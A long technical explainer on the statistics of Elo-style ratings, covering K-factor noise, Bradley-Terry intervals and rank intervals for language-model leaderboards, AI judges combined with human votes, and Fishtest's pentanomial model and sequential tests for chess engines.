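The ratings were fairly stable when one model won 60% of the time. When the win rate was near 50%, a single order of the games often put the wrong model ahead, and a higher K made this worse. The noise formula explains both results. With K at 16, the gap between two running ratings has a standard deviation of 53 points. A 60% win probability corresponds to a 70-point lead, so the weaker model should finish ahead in about 9% of orders. A 51% win probability corresponds to a 7-point lead, so the weaker model should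 finish ahead in about 45% of orders.

Boubdir and colleagues found the same pattern in human votes on 400 prompts. Flan-T5-XXL beat the smaller Flan-T5-XL with 64% of the votes and stayed ahead in all the settings. Two versions of the Dolly language model split the votes 51% to 49%, and which one ranked higher depended on K and on the order of the votes.

The paper recommends averaging the final ratings over at least 100 random orders. This removes the dependence on order, but not the luck in the votes. If all 400 prompts produced a decisive vote, a 51% share of the votes is a lead of 7 points with a 95% margin of ±34. Averaging over a million orders would make the ranking of the two Dolly models very stable, but it still wouldn't show which one people prefer.

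The same distinction explains why the margins of error that LMSYS calculated by shuffling votes were too wide. The spread across shuffles measures the noise from K, which stays about the same as votes accumulate, while sampling error keeps shrinking.

Another of the paper's findings is an effect of the starting value. In a simulation with three models, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time. With K at 1, the average over 100 orders put C 19 points above B, although B was slightly stronger. Boubdir and colleagues present this as a case where Elo ratings fail to preserve the true order, and suggest that K = 1 may be too slow. The slow updates are enough to explain the result, because B loses many points to A, while C, which plays only B, needs hundreds of games for its rating to fall from 1400 to near B's. With 1,000 games per pairing, the linearised update gives C a final lead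 of about 15 points. With K at 16, the ratings had time to settle, and B finished 8 points above C, close to the true gap of 7.

### Choosing K for a given number of games

A small K leaves too much of the starting error and a large K adds too much noise, so for any number of games there is a best value in between. After n games, the mean squared error of a running rating is approximately

x₀²r + (sK/2)(1 − r), where r = (1 − a)²ⁿ

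and x₀ is the typical starting error. Minimising this for equal opponents gives the following values:

| Typical starting error | Games | Best K | Typical error with that K | Standard error of a fit to the games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 100 | 7 | 29 points | 35 points |
| 200 | 100 | 17 | 42 | 35 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 13 | 11 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 16 | 11 |

The running rating beats the fit only in the first row, where the starting rating contains information that a fit to the games alone doesn't use. In the other rows, the running rating wastes part of the evidence even with the best constant K.

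*MSE-optimal K-factor of the Elo rating system for round-robin tournament* (Chan, 2022) derives the K that minimises the mean squared error of the ratings when every player meets every other. This K depends strongly on the number of players and on how far the ratings before the tournament tend to be from the true strengths. Chan also showed that if the players repeat the tournament many times before a single update with the best K, the new ratings come close to the true strengths, because the best K shrinks as the number of repetitions grows.

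Zanco and colleagues tested their formula for the best K on ten seasons of the Italian men's volleyball league, which had 12 to 15 teams playing 22 to 28 matches each. With K at about 17, a normal value in chess, the ratings had not settled by the end of the season, but with K at about 150 they had. Such a large K suited this league because all the teams started with the same rating, while their estimated strengths had a standard deviation of roughly 190 to 330 points. With K at about 430, the final ratings were hardly better than the starting ones.

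If all players start with the same rating, updating the ratings makes them worse in the long run when K is larger than about 2σ²/s, where σ is the standard deviation of the true strengths, because the long-run noise then exceeds the starting error. For a group of models with a standard deviation of 50 points, the limit is 29. With the popular K of 32, their running ratings would end up further from the truth, on average, than if they had never been updated.

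### Ways to remove the noise

If the competitors don't change, the simplest remedy is to reduce K as games accumulate. For equal opponents, setting K to 4s/t at game t gives every game the same weight in the final rating, so the error falls as it would in a fixed match. K is then 23 at game 30, 7 at game 100 and 0.7 at game 1,000. It needs an upper limit, because the formula would produce enormous rating jumps in the first few games. FIDE's rules resemble the early part of this schedule, since a newcomer's K drops from 40 to 20 after 30 games. However, the strongest players have a permanent K of 10, so the noise in their ratings never disappears.

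Another remedy is to keep K constant and average the running rating over time. In *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) proved, for a version of Elo that caps the ratings, that the average taken after an initial period is close to the true strengths with high probability. With a suitably small K, their bound on the error shrinks almost as fast as the known bounds for methods that fit all the games together.

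A rough calculation shows why averaging works so well. Successive running ratings are correlated over about one settling time, so an average over n games contains about n divided by twice the settling time independent values. Dividing the running rating's variance, sK/2, by that number gives 4s²/n, which does not depend on K and equals the variance of a rating estimated from an even match of n games. Averaging a K = 32 rating over 1,000 games reduces its standard deviation from 53 points to about 11. More games do not reduce the bias of the average rating. For K = 32 and an expected score of 90%, this bias is 6 points, as large as the sampling error after roughly 10,000 games.

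Mark Glickman's Glicko system adjusts the size of rating updates separately for each player. *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments* (Glickman, 1999) introduced a quick way to estimate the changing strengths of tens of thousands of players. Each player has a rating and a rating deviation (RD), which is the standard error of that rating. Every game lowers the RD. Periods without games raise it from RD to √(RD² + c²), up to a maximum of 350, where c reflects how much players' strengths tend to change.

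In Glicko, the RD sets the size of each update, as K does in Elo. Against an equal opponent with a precisely known rating, a Glicko update equals an Elo update with K = RD²/s, where RD is the value after the game. K is about 350 for a newcomer whose RD before the game is 350, and about 14 for a player whose RD before the game is 50. Results against opponents with uncertain ratings count for less. If c is zero, the RD after n even games is close to 2s/√n, the standard error of a fixed match.

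Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, says Elo's basic weakness is that it treats all ratings as equally precise, so a rating keeps moving even after the results have established a player's strength. Glicko-2 also makes larger updates after a run of surprising results, to respond to sudden changes in skill. This is useful for a teenager who has just improved, but a fixed program's surprising results are just luck, so larger updates add noise. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) extends the approach to draws by letting the chance of a draw depend on how strong the two players are, and applies the model to correspondence chess.

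For competitors that don't change, refitting all the games is usually best, since it also removes the need for a starting value. The main drawback used to be the amount of calculation, which is trivial for a few dozen models on a modern computer. *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which language models write programs that compete against each other over 15 rounds, computes its Elo ratings with a Bradley-Terry fit. In repeated analyses of randomly resampled results, more than 98% of the pairwise orderings agreed with the published ranking.

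Refitting also works for players whose strength changes, provided that the model includes the change. *Whole-History Ratings* estimates each player's strength at every point in time from the complete record. A new result can then revise the estimate of how strong an opponent was last year, which improves the estimate of the player who beat that opponent. In the paper's tests, this method predicted results better than updating ratings game by game or giving old games less weight.

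### When a constant K makes sense

A constant K is reasonable when strength itself keeps changing, because old games then describe a player who no longer exists. Suppose a player's true strength wanders at random, with a typical change of w points per game. Against equal opponents, the long-run mean squared error becomes

sK/2 + 2sw²/K

The first term is the noise described earlier, and the second is the error from lagging behind changes in the player's strength, which a larger K reduces. The sum is smallest when K = 2w. FIDE's K of 10 would suit a player whose strength typically changes by 5 points per game, or about 50 over 100 games. A K of 32 would suit a player whose strength typically changes by 16 points per game, or about 160 over 100 games.

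Steadily improving players also need a large K. Their ratings lag behind their strength by the gain per game times the settling time. If a young player gains 2 points of strength per game, the rating ends up about 140 points too low with K at 10 and about 35 with K at 40. This is a good reason for FIDE to give newcomers the higher value.

For a language model with fixed weights or a single release of a chess engine, w is zero and so is the best long-run K. If a company changes a commercial model without renaming it, a running rating with K at 32 reflects 95% of the change after about 65 games. But if the date of the change is known, rating the two versions separately is better, as LMSYS did with GPT-4. If the date is unknown, a constant K helps only when the change is large compared with the noise, so a 20-point improvement could not be seen in a running rating that swings by 53 points even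 when the model's strength is constant.

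## Intervals for scores, differences and ranks among many systems

Ten systems form 45 pairs, and some of those pairs may have played few games or none. A Bradley-Terry fit estimates all the strengths together, so the error in the difference between two systems' strengths can depend even on games that neither of them played.

### The network of games

If system i beat system j wᵢⱼ times, the fit looks for the strengths θ that maximise the log-likelihood

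ln L = Σ ( wᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ ln pⱼᵢ )

where pᵢⱼ is the model's probability that i beats j, and the sum runs over all pairs that have met. At the maximum, each system's total expected score equals the total it actually scored.

The likelihood does not always have a maximum at finite ratings. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) cites a condition that Ford proved in 1957: each group must have won at least one game against the other, however the systems are split into two groups. A model that has lost every game violates this condition, and its estimated rating falls without limit, as it does for the loser of a clean sweep between two players.

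Han and colleagues analyse the error in a rating difference by treating the network of games as an electrical circuit. Each pair of systems that has played is a resistor with resistance 1/(n p(1 − p)), where n is the number of games and p the expected score. The variance of the difference between any two systems is s² times the effective resistance between them, which is the resistance a meter would measure if connected to both. They proved this for large networks that are well enough connected. With only two systems, this gives the formula for a single match.

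Suppose A and B never play each other, but each plays 100 games against C, without draws. A wins 60 of its games and B wins 50. The estimated ratings of B and C are then equal, and A's is 70 points higher. The standard error is 35.5 points for the difference between A and C and 34.7 for the difference between B and C. These two estimates come from separate games, so their variances add, and the standard error for the difference between A and B is √(35.5² + 34.7²), or 49.6 points. The 95% interval for A's lead over B runs from −27 to +168. If A had instead played B directly and won 60 games to 40, the estimated lead would still be 70 points, but the interval would run from +1 to +140.

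The next table shows the margin for A against B under different schedules, assuming that all three systems are equally strong:

| Games played | Direct A–B games with the same precision | 95% margin on A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| A–C 100, B–C 100 | 50 | ±96 |
| A–C 1,000, B–C 100 | 91 | ±71 |
| A–B 100 | 100 | ±68 |
| 100 for each of the three pairs | 150 | ±56 |
| A–B 200 | 200 | ±48 |

An indirect game in the first row gives a quarter as much information as a direct one. The shorter match limits the precision of the whole comparison, so even a million games between A and C would not bring the margin below ±68 if B has played only 100 games against C. A much stronger common opponent also widens the margin. If A and B each score 10% against C, the margin in the first row grows to ±160.

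When systems share many opponents, indirect comparisons through those opponents reduce the number of direct games each pair needs for a given margin. If ten equal systems play 20 games per pair, every difference has a margin of ±68 Elo points, the same as after 100 direct games. The tournament takes 900 games, while 45 separate 100-game matches would take 4,500. Han and colleagues also show that adding games between any two systems never raises the resistance between any other pair.

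Chatbot rankings rely heavily on such chains. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.37 million Arena battles between 129 models, recorded up to September 2024. Only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs had met, so the other 58% could be compared only through other models. The margin for a chain accounts only for chance, not for a mismatch like the one Flick and colleagues found between three settings of Stockfish.

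### What a single system's interval measures

Since a fit determines only differences, the margin on a single rating describes the difference from whatever the publisher holds fixed. LMSYS set one model's score to zero in its formulas, while Ameli and colleagues set the average of all the scores to zero. If A and B each play C 100 times and all three are equally strong, the choice gives these 95% margins:

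| Held fixed | A | B | C | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | ±68 | ±68 | 0 | ±96 |
| A | 0 | ±96 | ±68 | ±96 |
| The average | ±51 | ±51 | ±32 | ±96 |

The games are the same in all three rows, and so is the margin on the difference between A and B. An anchor system's rating is fixed by definition, so it has no margin of error, however few games the system has played. If it has played few, every other system gets a wide interval, because error in measuring the anchor's strength shifts all the other ratings up or down together. This shared error cancels out in the difference between any two of the other systems.

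*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) proves that fixing the average score minimizes the sum of the variances of the estimated scores, and recommends it for that reason. This constraint makes published error bars shorter but does not make the ranking more certain.

To get the error of a difference from the errors of two ratings, one also needs their covariance, which measures how far the two errors move together:

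Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

With the average fixed, the errors of A and B in the example tend to go in opposite directions. Ignoring this covariance when combining their ±51 margins gives a margin of ±72 on the difference, but the correct margin is ±96. In a long list where all pairs have played equally often, the covariance is close to zero if the average is fixed, so ignoring it has little effect. If an anchor system is fixed instead, ignoring the covariance makes the margin on a difference about 40% too wide.

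### Information, sandwich and bootstrap

One way to get these variances is from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its maximum, which statisticians call the information. A sharp peak means that slightly different strengths would explain the results much worse, so the error is small. The information is a matrix with a row and a column for each system. A system's diagonal entry is the sum of n p(1 − p) over its opponents, and the entry for a pair is −n p(1 − p). For the example with equal strengths, it is

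| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 25 | 0 | −25 |
| **B** | 0 | 25 | −25 |
| **C** | −25 | −25 | 50 |

Holding C's rating fixed means deleting its row and column, inverting the remaining matrix and multiplying by s². A and B then each have a variance of s²/25, or a standard error of 34.7 points. This method assumes that the games are independent, that there are enough of them for the estimates to be approximately normal, and that the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, which also rules out ties.

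The "sandwich" method drops the assumption that the model is right. It measures the luck from the results instead of taking it from the model, and places this measurement between two copies of the inverse information:

V = I⁻¹ M I⁻¹

Here I is the information matrix, and M is a matrix of the same shape that sums each game's squared difference between the actual and predicted scores. If the model is right, M is close to I and V is close to I⁻¹.

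Suppose A and C each win 40 of their 100 battles and tie the other 20. The fit predicts a score of 0.5 for each battle. The actual score differs from this by 0.5 in a decisive battle and by 0 in a tie, so M contains 20 where I contains 25. The margin shrinks from ±68 to ±61, and the formula for draws gives the same result. On Arena, 20.4% of the votes that Ameli and colleagues analysed were ties, so the correction is larger there than on SciArena.

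LMSYS points out that sandwich intervals remain valid in large samples even when no set of strengths reproduces the true win rates. In that case, they are intervals for the best-fitting strengths, which may still predict some pairs badly. The best-fitting strengths also depend on how often each pair meets, so LMSYS divides each vote's weight by the probability that the site chose that pair. This gives all pairs equal influence on average.

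Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, tested how much the weights matter. They simulated 10,000 battles among ten language models, with a program scoring the answers instead of human voters. After a short start-up phase, the simulated site picked 90% of its battles from pairs among the current top five and the rest at random. They calculated 90% intervals for all 45 differences and looked at the difference whose interval missed the true value most often. Its interval contained the true value in 40% of simulations without weights and 88% with them. When the site chose pairs almost uniformly, the result was 88% with or without weights.

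The bootstrap estimates intervals by resampling the battles instead of by algebra. From a record of 10,000 battles, one draws 10,000 at random with replacement, so some battles appear several times and others not at all, and then refits the ratings. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of A's rating are the ends of its 95% interval. For the difference between A and B, one subtracts B's rating from A's in each refit and takes the same percentiles of the results, which accounts for the covariance between the two ratings.

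Like the sandwich estimator, the bootstrap does not require the Bradley-Terry model to be correct, but it does assume that the battles are independent and the recorded ones are representative. It is unreliable when a rating depends on very few results. After a 99–1 match, 37% of the resamples contain no loss and give an infinite rating difference. If some people cast many votes each, resampling people instead of votes accounts for the similarity between one person's votes.

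LMSYS compared sandwich intervals with intervals from a version of the bootstrap in simulations, and chose the sandwich intervals because they were shorter in large samples. In simulated votes on 4 to 20 models, LMSYS's intervals for single scores contained the true values about as often as they should.

### Overlapping intervals

Suppose A is rated 1208 and B 1200, each with a 95% margin of ±5, and the errors are independent. Their intervals, 1203 to 1213 and 1195 to 1205, overlap, but A's rating is unlikely to be much too high while B's is much too low. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the margin for the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. The 95% interval for the 8-point difference therefore runs from about 1 to 15, which excludes zero.

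The two intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 10 points, but a gap between 7.1 and 10 points is significant even though they overlap. Requiring the intervals to separate raises the threshold for a difference from 1.96 to 2.77 standard errors. This reduces how often two equal systems appear different from 5% to 0.6% of comparisons, but it also misses more real differences. If A is truly 8 points better, a test of the difference detects this 60% of the time, while requiring separate intervals detects it 29% of the time.

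Another common shortcut, checking whether B's rating lies outside A's interval, is too lenient. A 6-point gap would pass even though it is smaller than the 7.1-point margin on the difference.

In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) give ratings for 45 models from a public set of Arena votes. DeepSeek-R1 (the May 2025 version) has 1076.5 ± 7.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash has 1063.8 ± 5.9. Their intervals overlap by less than half a point. If the errors are independent, the 12.7-point gap has a margin of error of 9.3 points, so a test of this pair would favour DeepSeek-R1. However, the test is valid only for a pair chosen in advance, and someone who searches the 45 models for significant gaps has 990 pairs to choose from.

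### Why ranks need stricter intervals

A system's rank is one plus the number of systems better than it. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) explains that the rank therefore depends on the score differences between that system and all the others, so a separate 95% interval for each difference is not enough to give a 95% interval for the rank.

Suppose 20 systems are equally strong and every pair has played the same number of games. On average, 9.5 of the 190 pairwise differences will be significant at the 95% level, and each will imply a false ordering. At least one false ordering appears in 92% of repetitions. The overlap rule reduces this to 38%, still far above 5%.

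With simultaneous intervals, in 95% of repetitions, every interval in the set contains its true value. To build them, Sargent and colleagues use the estimated variances and covariances to simulate many sets of errors in the ratings. For each set, they divide the error in every pairwise difference by that difference's standard error and record the largest result. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces 1.96 in all the intervals. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) use the same kind of maximum in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, where they call a pair "unresolved" if its interval includes zero.

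Counting the systems that are clearly better or worse than a given system then gives an interval for its rank. If 3 of 20 systems are clearly better than A and 12 are clearly worse, A's rank is between 4 and 8. If all the intervals for the differences are correct, all the rank intervals are too.

How much larger a difference must be depends on the method. For 20 equal systems:

| Method | What the 95% applies to | Difference required, in standard errors |
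|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | One pair chosen in advance | 1.96 |
| Holm's procedure | One system's comparisons with the other 19 | up to 3.01 |
| Simulated maximum | All 190 pairs | 3.54 |
| Bonferroni correction (the 5% divided equally among the pairs) | All 190 pairs | 3.65 |
| Chi-square region | All pairs and every other weighted comparison of the scores | 5.49 |

LMSYS used a chi-square region for its approximate ranks and noted that it made the intervals looser. The region also covers comparisons that don't affect a ranking, such as the average of A and B against the average of C and D. Using the simulated maximum avoids most of this extra width, but intervals for all pairs still need about 3.3 times as many games to be as short as ordinary intervals.

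The extra width of simultaneous intervals is worthwhile for readers who choose which models to look at after seeing the results. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) explains that simultaneous rank intervals keep their guarantee whichever models a reader picks. An interval that is right 95% of the time for a model named in advance can be wrong more often for whichever model finishes first, because luck probably helped that model.

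Rank intervals can be very wide in practice. Sargent and colleagues cite Arena's October 2026 mathematics ranking, where the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29.

### Rank intervals for one task and for new tasks

Neuhof and Benjamini construct confidence intervals for ranks, with a coverage guarantee that applies to one model at a time. For each model, they test whether every other model is better and whether it is worse, and apply Holm's procedure separately to the two groups of tests. The procedure compares the smallest p-value with the strictest threshold, loosens the threshold slightly after each significant result, and stops at the first non-significant one. The model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models found to be better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number found to be worse.

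They applied this to the Arena votes, using the 45 models with more than 2,000 battles. About half of the rank intervals matched Arena's own rank spreads, which come from an overlap rule, and almost all the others were wider. GPT-4.1's, for example, widened from 10–19 to 9–20. The changes are small because the overlap rule is already fairly strict. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its interval of 4–8, so DeepSeek-R1 does not count as clearly better than it. The gap between them is about 2.7 standard errors, and Holm's procedure requires about 3.2 at that point. The 95% confidence level applies to each model separately, so on average about two of the 45 intervals could still be wrong.

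Bootstrapping the ranks directly is less reliable than using Holm's procedure. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, when some models were exactly tied, bootstrap rank intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, while Holm's intervals did so 98% of the time. Without ties, the figures were 98% for the bootstrap and 99.9% for Holm's procedure. Resampling starts from the observed order, so a model that came first by luck usually stays near the top in the resamples, even if it is no better than the others.

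The second level of their framework predicts a model's rank on a new task. They start with a rank interval for each known task, sort the lower ends and the upper ends separately, and take a quantile of each. On TabArena, which compares 44 prediction methods on 51 datasets, they used the 13th-lowest lower end and the 39th-lowest upper end. This interval has at least a 45% chance of containing the model's rank on a new dataset if that dataset comes from the same distribution as the old ones. The guarantee is weak, but in simulations with 200 results per task and no ties, such intervals contained the true rank 73% to 82% of the time.

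The two levels can lead to different conclusions from a single Elo list. TabArena's Elo ratings placed one version of k-nearest neighbours, a simple method that predicts from the most similar known cases, above five other methods. But the rank intervals across the datasets put all versions of k-nearest neighbours at the bottom. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The rank intervals separated several groups of models in high-school macroeconomics but none in abstract algebra.

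More questions per subject would narrow the interval for each subject, but not necessarily the prediction interval for a new subject, because a model's true ability can vary between subjects.

### Adding an AI judge to human votes

Human votes are expensive, so some rankings use a strong language model as the judge. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) combines many of the judge's verdicts with a smaller number of human votes to correct for the judge's disagreement with people. The method estimates each model's win rate against a randomly chosen opponent, so it does not need the Bradley-Terry model. A chi-square confidence region for the win rates shows which pairs of models clearly differ. Counting the models clearly above and clearly below a given model then gives its set of possible ranks. In large samples, the probability that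 every set contains its model's true rank is at least the chosen level.

They tested this on 12 models and 14,947 battles from Chatbot Arena, each with one human vote and verdicts from three AI judges. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they drew 6,336 battles and used the human votes for only 990 of them. For comparison, they calculated ranks from the human votes on all 6,336. With GPT-4 as the only judge, the rank that appeared most often in a model's set differed from the human result for 7 of the 12 models, including the top two. When they added the 990 human votes, it differed for 3 models.

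The human result in that test is an estimate, so Chatzi and colleagues also simulated eight models with known ranks and 50,000 comparisons. They wanted all the rank sets to be correct in 90% of repetitions. When they used only the judge's verdicts, this happened in 38% of repetitions with the best of three simulated judges, 13% with the next and 0% with the worst. The intervals were narrow because there were so many verdicts, but they were centred on the judge's preferences instead of people's.

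Sargent and colleagues extend the method to sites that choose pairs based on earlier votes, and they use the simulated maximum instead of the chi-square region. In their simulations with ten models and 10,000 battles, adding an AI judge's verdicts on 30,000 further prompts shortened the score intervals by 19%. The average width of the rank sets fell less, from 2.07 to 1.87, because a rank set shrinks only when another pair of models becomes clearly different.

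They also measured how often 10,000 battles were enough to identify the best model. With pairs chosen at random and no AI judge, the intervals correctly identified it in 38% of simulations. Concentrating battles on models that might still be the best raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%. In the simulations that favoured the current top five, the estimated order of all ten models matched the true order only 29% of the time without the judge and 36% with it.

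## Repeated matches between game-playing systems

Someone who tests game-playing programs can choose how many games to run, whereas a chatbot ranking depends on the votes that visitors happen to cast. Fishtest, the testing system used by Stockfish's developers, plays each proposed change to the engine against the previous version, often for tens of thousands of games. Most changes are worth a few Elo points at best, so luck would hide their effect in a shorter match.

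Testers can run so many games because each one is short. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for engine programmers, includes a test in which each side has 8 seconds for the whole game plus 0.08 seconds per move. At that speed, an 80-move game takes at most 29 seconds. Fishtest spreads its games over many contributors' computers. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* describes a chi-squared test that Fishtest uses to find machines whose results differ too much from the rest.

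### Playing each opening twice

To avoid repeated games, testers start the engines from a long list of openings. Many of these openings favour one side, so the engines play each one twice and swap colours for the second game.

Swapping colours also reduces the effect of luck. Suppose A and B are equal, there are no draws, and an opening gives White an advantage worth 200 Elo points. A should then score 76% with White and 24% with Black. Its expected total over the two games is one point, the same as from a balanced opening, but the variance of each game is 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.18, instead of 0.25. The variance of the total is therefore 27% lower. A tester who only counts wins and losses would miss this reduction, because the usual formula, applied to an even overall score, gives a variance of 0.25 per game.

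Fishtest therefore treats each pair of games as a single result. The new version can score 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points from a pair, and two draws count the same as one win for each side. The variance of the average score per pair is the variance of these pair results divided by the number of pairs. Stockfish's developers call this the pentanomial model, after its five outcomes, and report that it saves substantial testing resources compared with treating each game as a separate win, draw or loss.

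*Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* (Michel, 2019) measured the reduction in variance at about 15%, so the same precision takes about 15% fewer games. In the same discussion, Kai Laskos found reductions of 9% to 17%, depending on the openings and how long the engines searched. The 17% figure came from only 400 games (200 pairs), so its 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, and the differences between these figures may be due to chance.

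Michel wondered whether unbalanced openings were the cause, or whether similar engines simply tend to play similar games from the same position. Laskos's results favour the openings. The reduction was 12% for two successive versions of Stockfish and also for two versions much further apart. (Two identical copies searching a fixed number of positions were an exception. They split every pair, so the variance was zero.)

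Michel estimated that a 15% reduction would require the openings' advantages to have a standard deviation of 81 Elo points, with 64% of games ending in draws. Laskos had Stockfish play itself 100 times from each of 100 openings and found a standard deviation of about 70 points after subtracting the variation due to chance. Michel's formula gives an 11% reduction for 70 points, so unbalanced openings could explain most or all of the effect.

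The saving can also be small. The guide for programmers gives the results of a test with 4,186 games, in which the new version won 1,197, drew 1,959 and lost 1,030:

| Points from a pair | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 130 | 455 | 782 | 570 | 156 |

The new version leads by 13.9 Elo points. Scoring the games separately gives a 95% margin of ±7.7, and scoring them in pairs gives ±7.6, because pairing reduces the variance by only 3%. Pairing reduces the variance most when the openings are very uneven. Testers now often choose such openings because strong engines draw too many games from balanced ones.

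### Normalized Elo

Because draws make a given Elo difference easier to detect, Fishtest sets its tests in normalized Elo, which measures an engine's advantage relative to the luck in a single game:

normalized Elo = 347.4 × (average score − 0.5) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of one game's result. For games scored in pairs, σ is √2 times the standard deviation of the pair's average score. The constant is twice the scale constant s, so that normalized and ordinary Elo agree for nearly equal engines that never draw. Draws and paired openings reduce σ, which increases the normalized difference.

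The 13.9-point lead in the guide's example is 19.3 points in normalized Elo. In the 1,000-game match between two versions of Stockfish, where 79% of games were drawn, the winner's 19-point lead becomes 43 normalized points. In a close match of n games, the standard error of a normalized difference is 347.4/√n, whatever the share of draws. Fishtest uses the unit for this reason, since a test's expected length then depends only on its limits and not on the draw ratio or the openings, according to Stockfish's documentation. However, converting normalized Elo into an expected score requires knowing σ.

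### The sequential test, step by step

Fishtest uses a sequential test, which analyzes the results as they come in and stops when the evidence is strong enough, so the number of games is not fixed in advance.

The tester first chooses two hypotheses about the rating difference. For a change meant to strengthen the engine, H0 might be a gain of 0 points and H1 a gain of 5. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* recommends 0 and 10 for weaker engines or large expected gains. For a code cleanup that should not affect strength, it recommends −5 and 0 for strong engines, to test whether the change does harm.

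The program then keeps a running log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the results so far are under H1 than under H0. In a match without draws, an engine that is 5 points stronger wins 50.72% of its games, while an equal engine wins 50%. A win therefore adds ln(0.5072/0.5), or 0.0143, to the ratio, and a loss subtracts 0.0145, so strong evidence accumulates only over many games.

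The test stops when the ratio reaches one of two limits:

upper limit = ln((1 − β)/α), lower limit = ln(β/(1 − α))

where α is the chance of accepting a change worth exactly H0 and β the chance of rejecting one worth exactly H1. If both are 5%, the limits are ln 19 and −ln 19, or about ±2.94. The change passes when the results are 19 times as probable under H1 as under H0, and fails when they are 19 times as probable under H0.

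The tester may check after every game because any series of results that ends in a pass is about 19 times as probable under H1 as under H0. The total chance of passing must therefore also be about 19 times as large under H1. By the same reasoning, the chance of failing must be about 19 times as large under H0. Only pass rates of about 95% under H1 and 5% under H0 satisfy both conditions.

With draws and paired games, an Elo difference does not determine how often each of the five outcomes occurs. Fishtest uses a generalized version of the test, which fills in these unknown frequencies separately for each hypothesis with the values that best explain the results. The error rates are then approximate. For a test with hypotheses e₀ and e₁ and a measured difference ê, all in normalized Elo, the ratio after n games is close to

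n × (e₁ − e₀) × (ê − (e₀ + e₁)/2) / 347.4²

Each game pushes the ratio up if the measured difference is above the midpoint between the hypotheses, and down if it is below. In the guide's example, with hypotheses of 0 and 5, the formula gives 2.92, and the testing software reported 2.90. (If the hypotheses had been in ordinary Elo, the ratio would have been about 3.8.) The change passed because the reported ratio exceeded the test's upper limit of 2.89. That limit and the lower one, −2.25, correspond to a 5% chance of a false pass and a 10% chance of a false failure.

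Treating the ratio as a random walk gives the pass rate and average length for other true gains. These are the values for hypotheses of 0 and 5 normalized points and limits of ±2.94:

| True gain, normalized Elo | Chance of passing | Average number of games |
|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 0.3% | 14,100 |
| 0 | 5% | 25,600 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 41,900 |
| 5 | 95% | 25,600 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 9,500 |

A match of fixed length with the same error rates would need 52,300 games. The sequential test takes about half as many on average when either hypothesis is true, and far fewer when a change is very good or very bad. Individual tests can run much longer than the average, especially when the true gain is near the midpoint between the hypotheses. Moving the hypotheses closer together, to only 2 points apart, raises the average under either one to about 160,000 games.

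A change that passes may also have less than a 95% chance of being an improvement. Suppose programmers submit 100 changes, of which 10 add 5 points and 90 add nothing. On average, 9.5 of the good changes and 4.5 of the worthless ones pass, so almost a third of the accepted changes do nothing. Requiring every change to pass a second, independent test would reduce that share to about 2%.

### Stopping an ordinary test early

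The usual 95% interval is meant for a match of fixed length, and checking it repeatedly to decide when to stop makes false positives more likely. Suppose a tester plans 1,000 games between two equal engines, calculates the interval after every 100 games, and stops as soon as it excludes a rating difference of zero. The chance of declaring a difference that does not exist is then 19% instead of 5%. It is 14% with five equally spaced checks and 32% with fifty.

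Stopping a match at the first clear lead can make equal engines look different, because the score moves up and down by chance during play. One engine may be well ahead after 300 games and level again after 1,000. A tester who stops at 300 would record that engine as stronger, while one who checks only at the end would see a level score. Each extra check raises the chance of a false result, and a tester who kept playing and checking indefinitely would eventually find a "significant" difference between any two equal engines.

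Testers can easily make this mistake even while running a sequential test. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* advises that a lead larger than its 95% margin is generally sound, and that a tester who sees a smaller lead should let the test continue. Used as a stopping rule, this advice would amount to the repeated checking that inflates false positives. Testers have to base the decision to stop on the log-likelihood ratio, not on the interval.

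### Why the final score is a biased estimate

The sequential test controls how often it accepts worthless changes, but its final score exaggerates the gain from the changes it accepts. This happens because a lucky start makes the test stop before the luck can even out, while an unlucky start makes it continue. With hypotheses of 0 and 5 normalized points and an upper limit of 2.94, a test that passes after n games shows a gain of about 2.5 + 71,100/n points, which is 9.6 points after 10,000 games and 3.9 after 50,000. The gain shown is never below 2.5 points, even if the true gain is zero.

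For changes worth exactly 5 points, the random-walk calculation gives an average measured gain of 6.9 points among those that pass, or 6.4 if the 5% that fail are included. In the same calculation, the few worthless changes that pass also show an average gain of 6.9 points. Passing tests stop at the same ratio for both kinds of change, and their stopping times have the same distribution, so the final score can't distinguish a worthless change from one worth 5 points.

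Stockfish's documentation describes a separate formula that estimates the Elo difference from a completed test and accounts for the random walk of the ratio. According to the programmers' guide, the test itself does not measure the exact difference. A new match with a fixed number of games, played after the change has passed, gives an unbiased estimate.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

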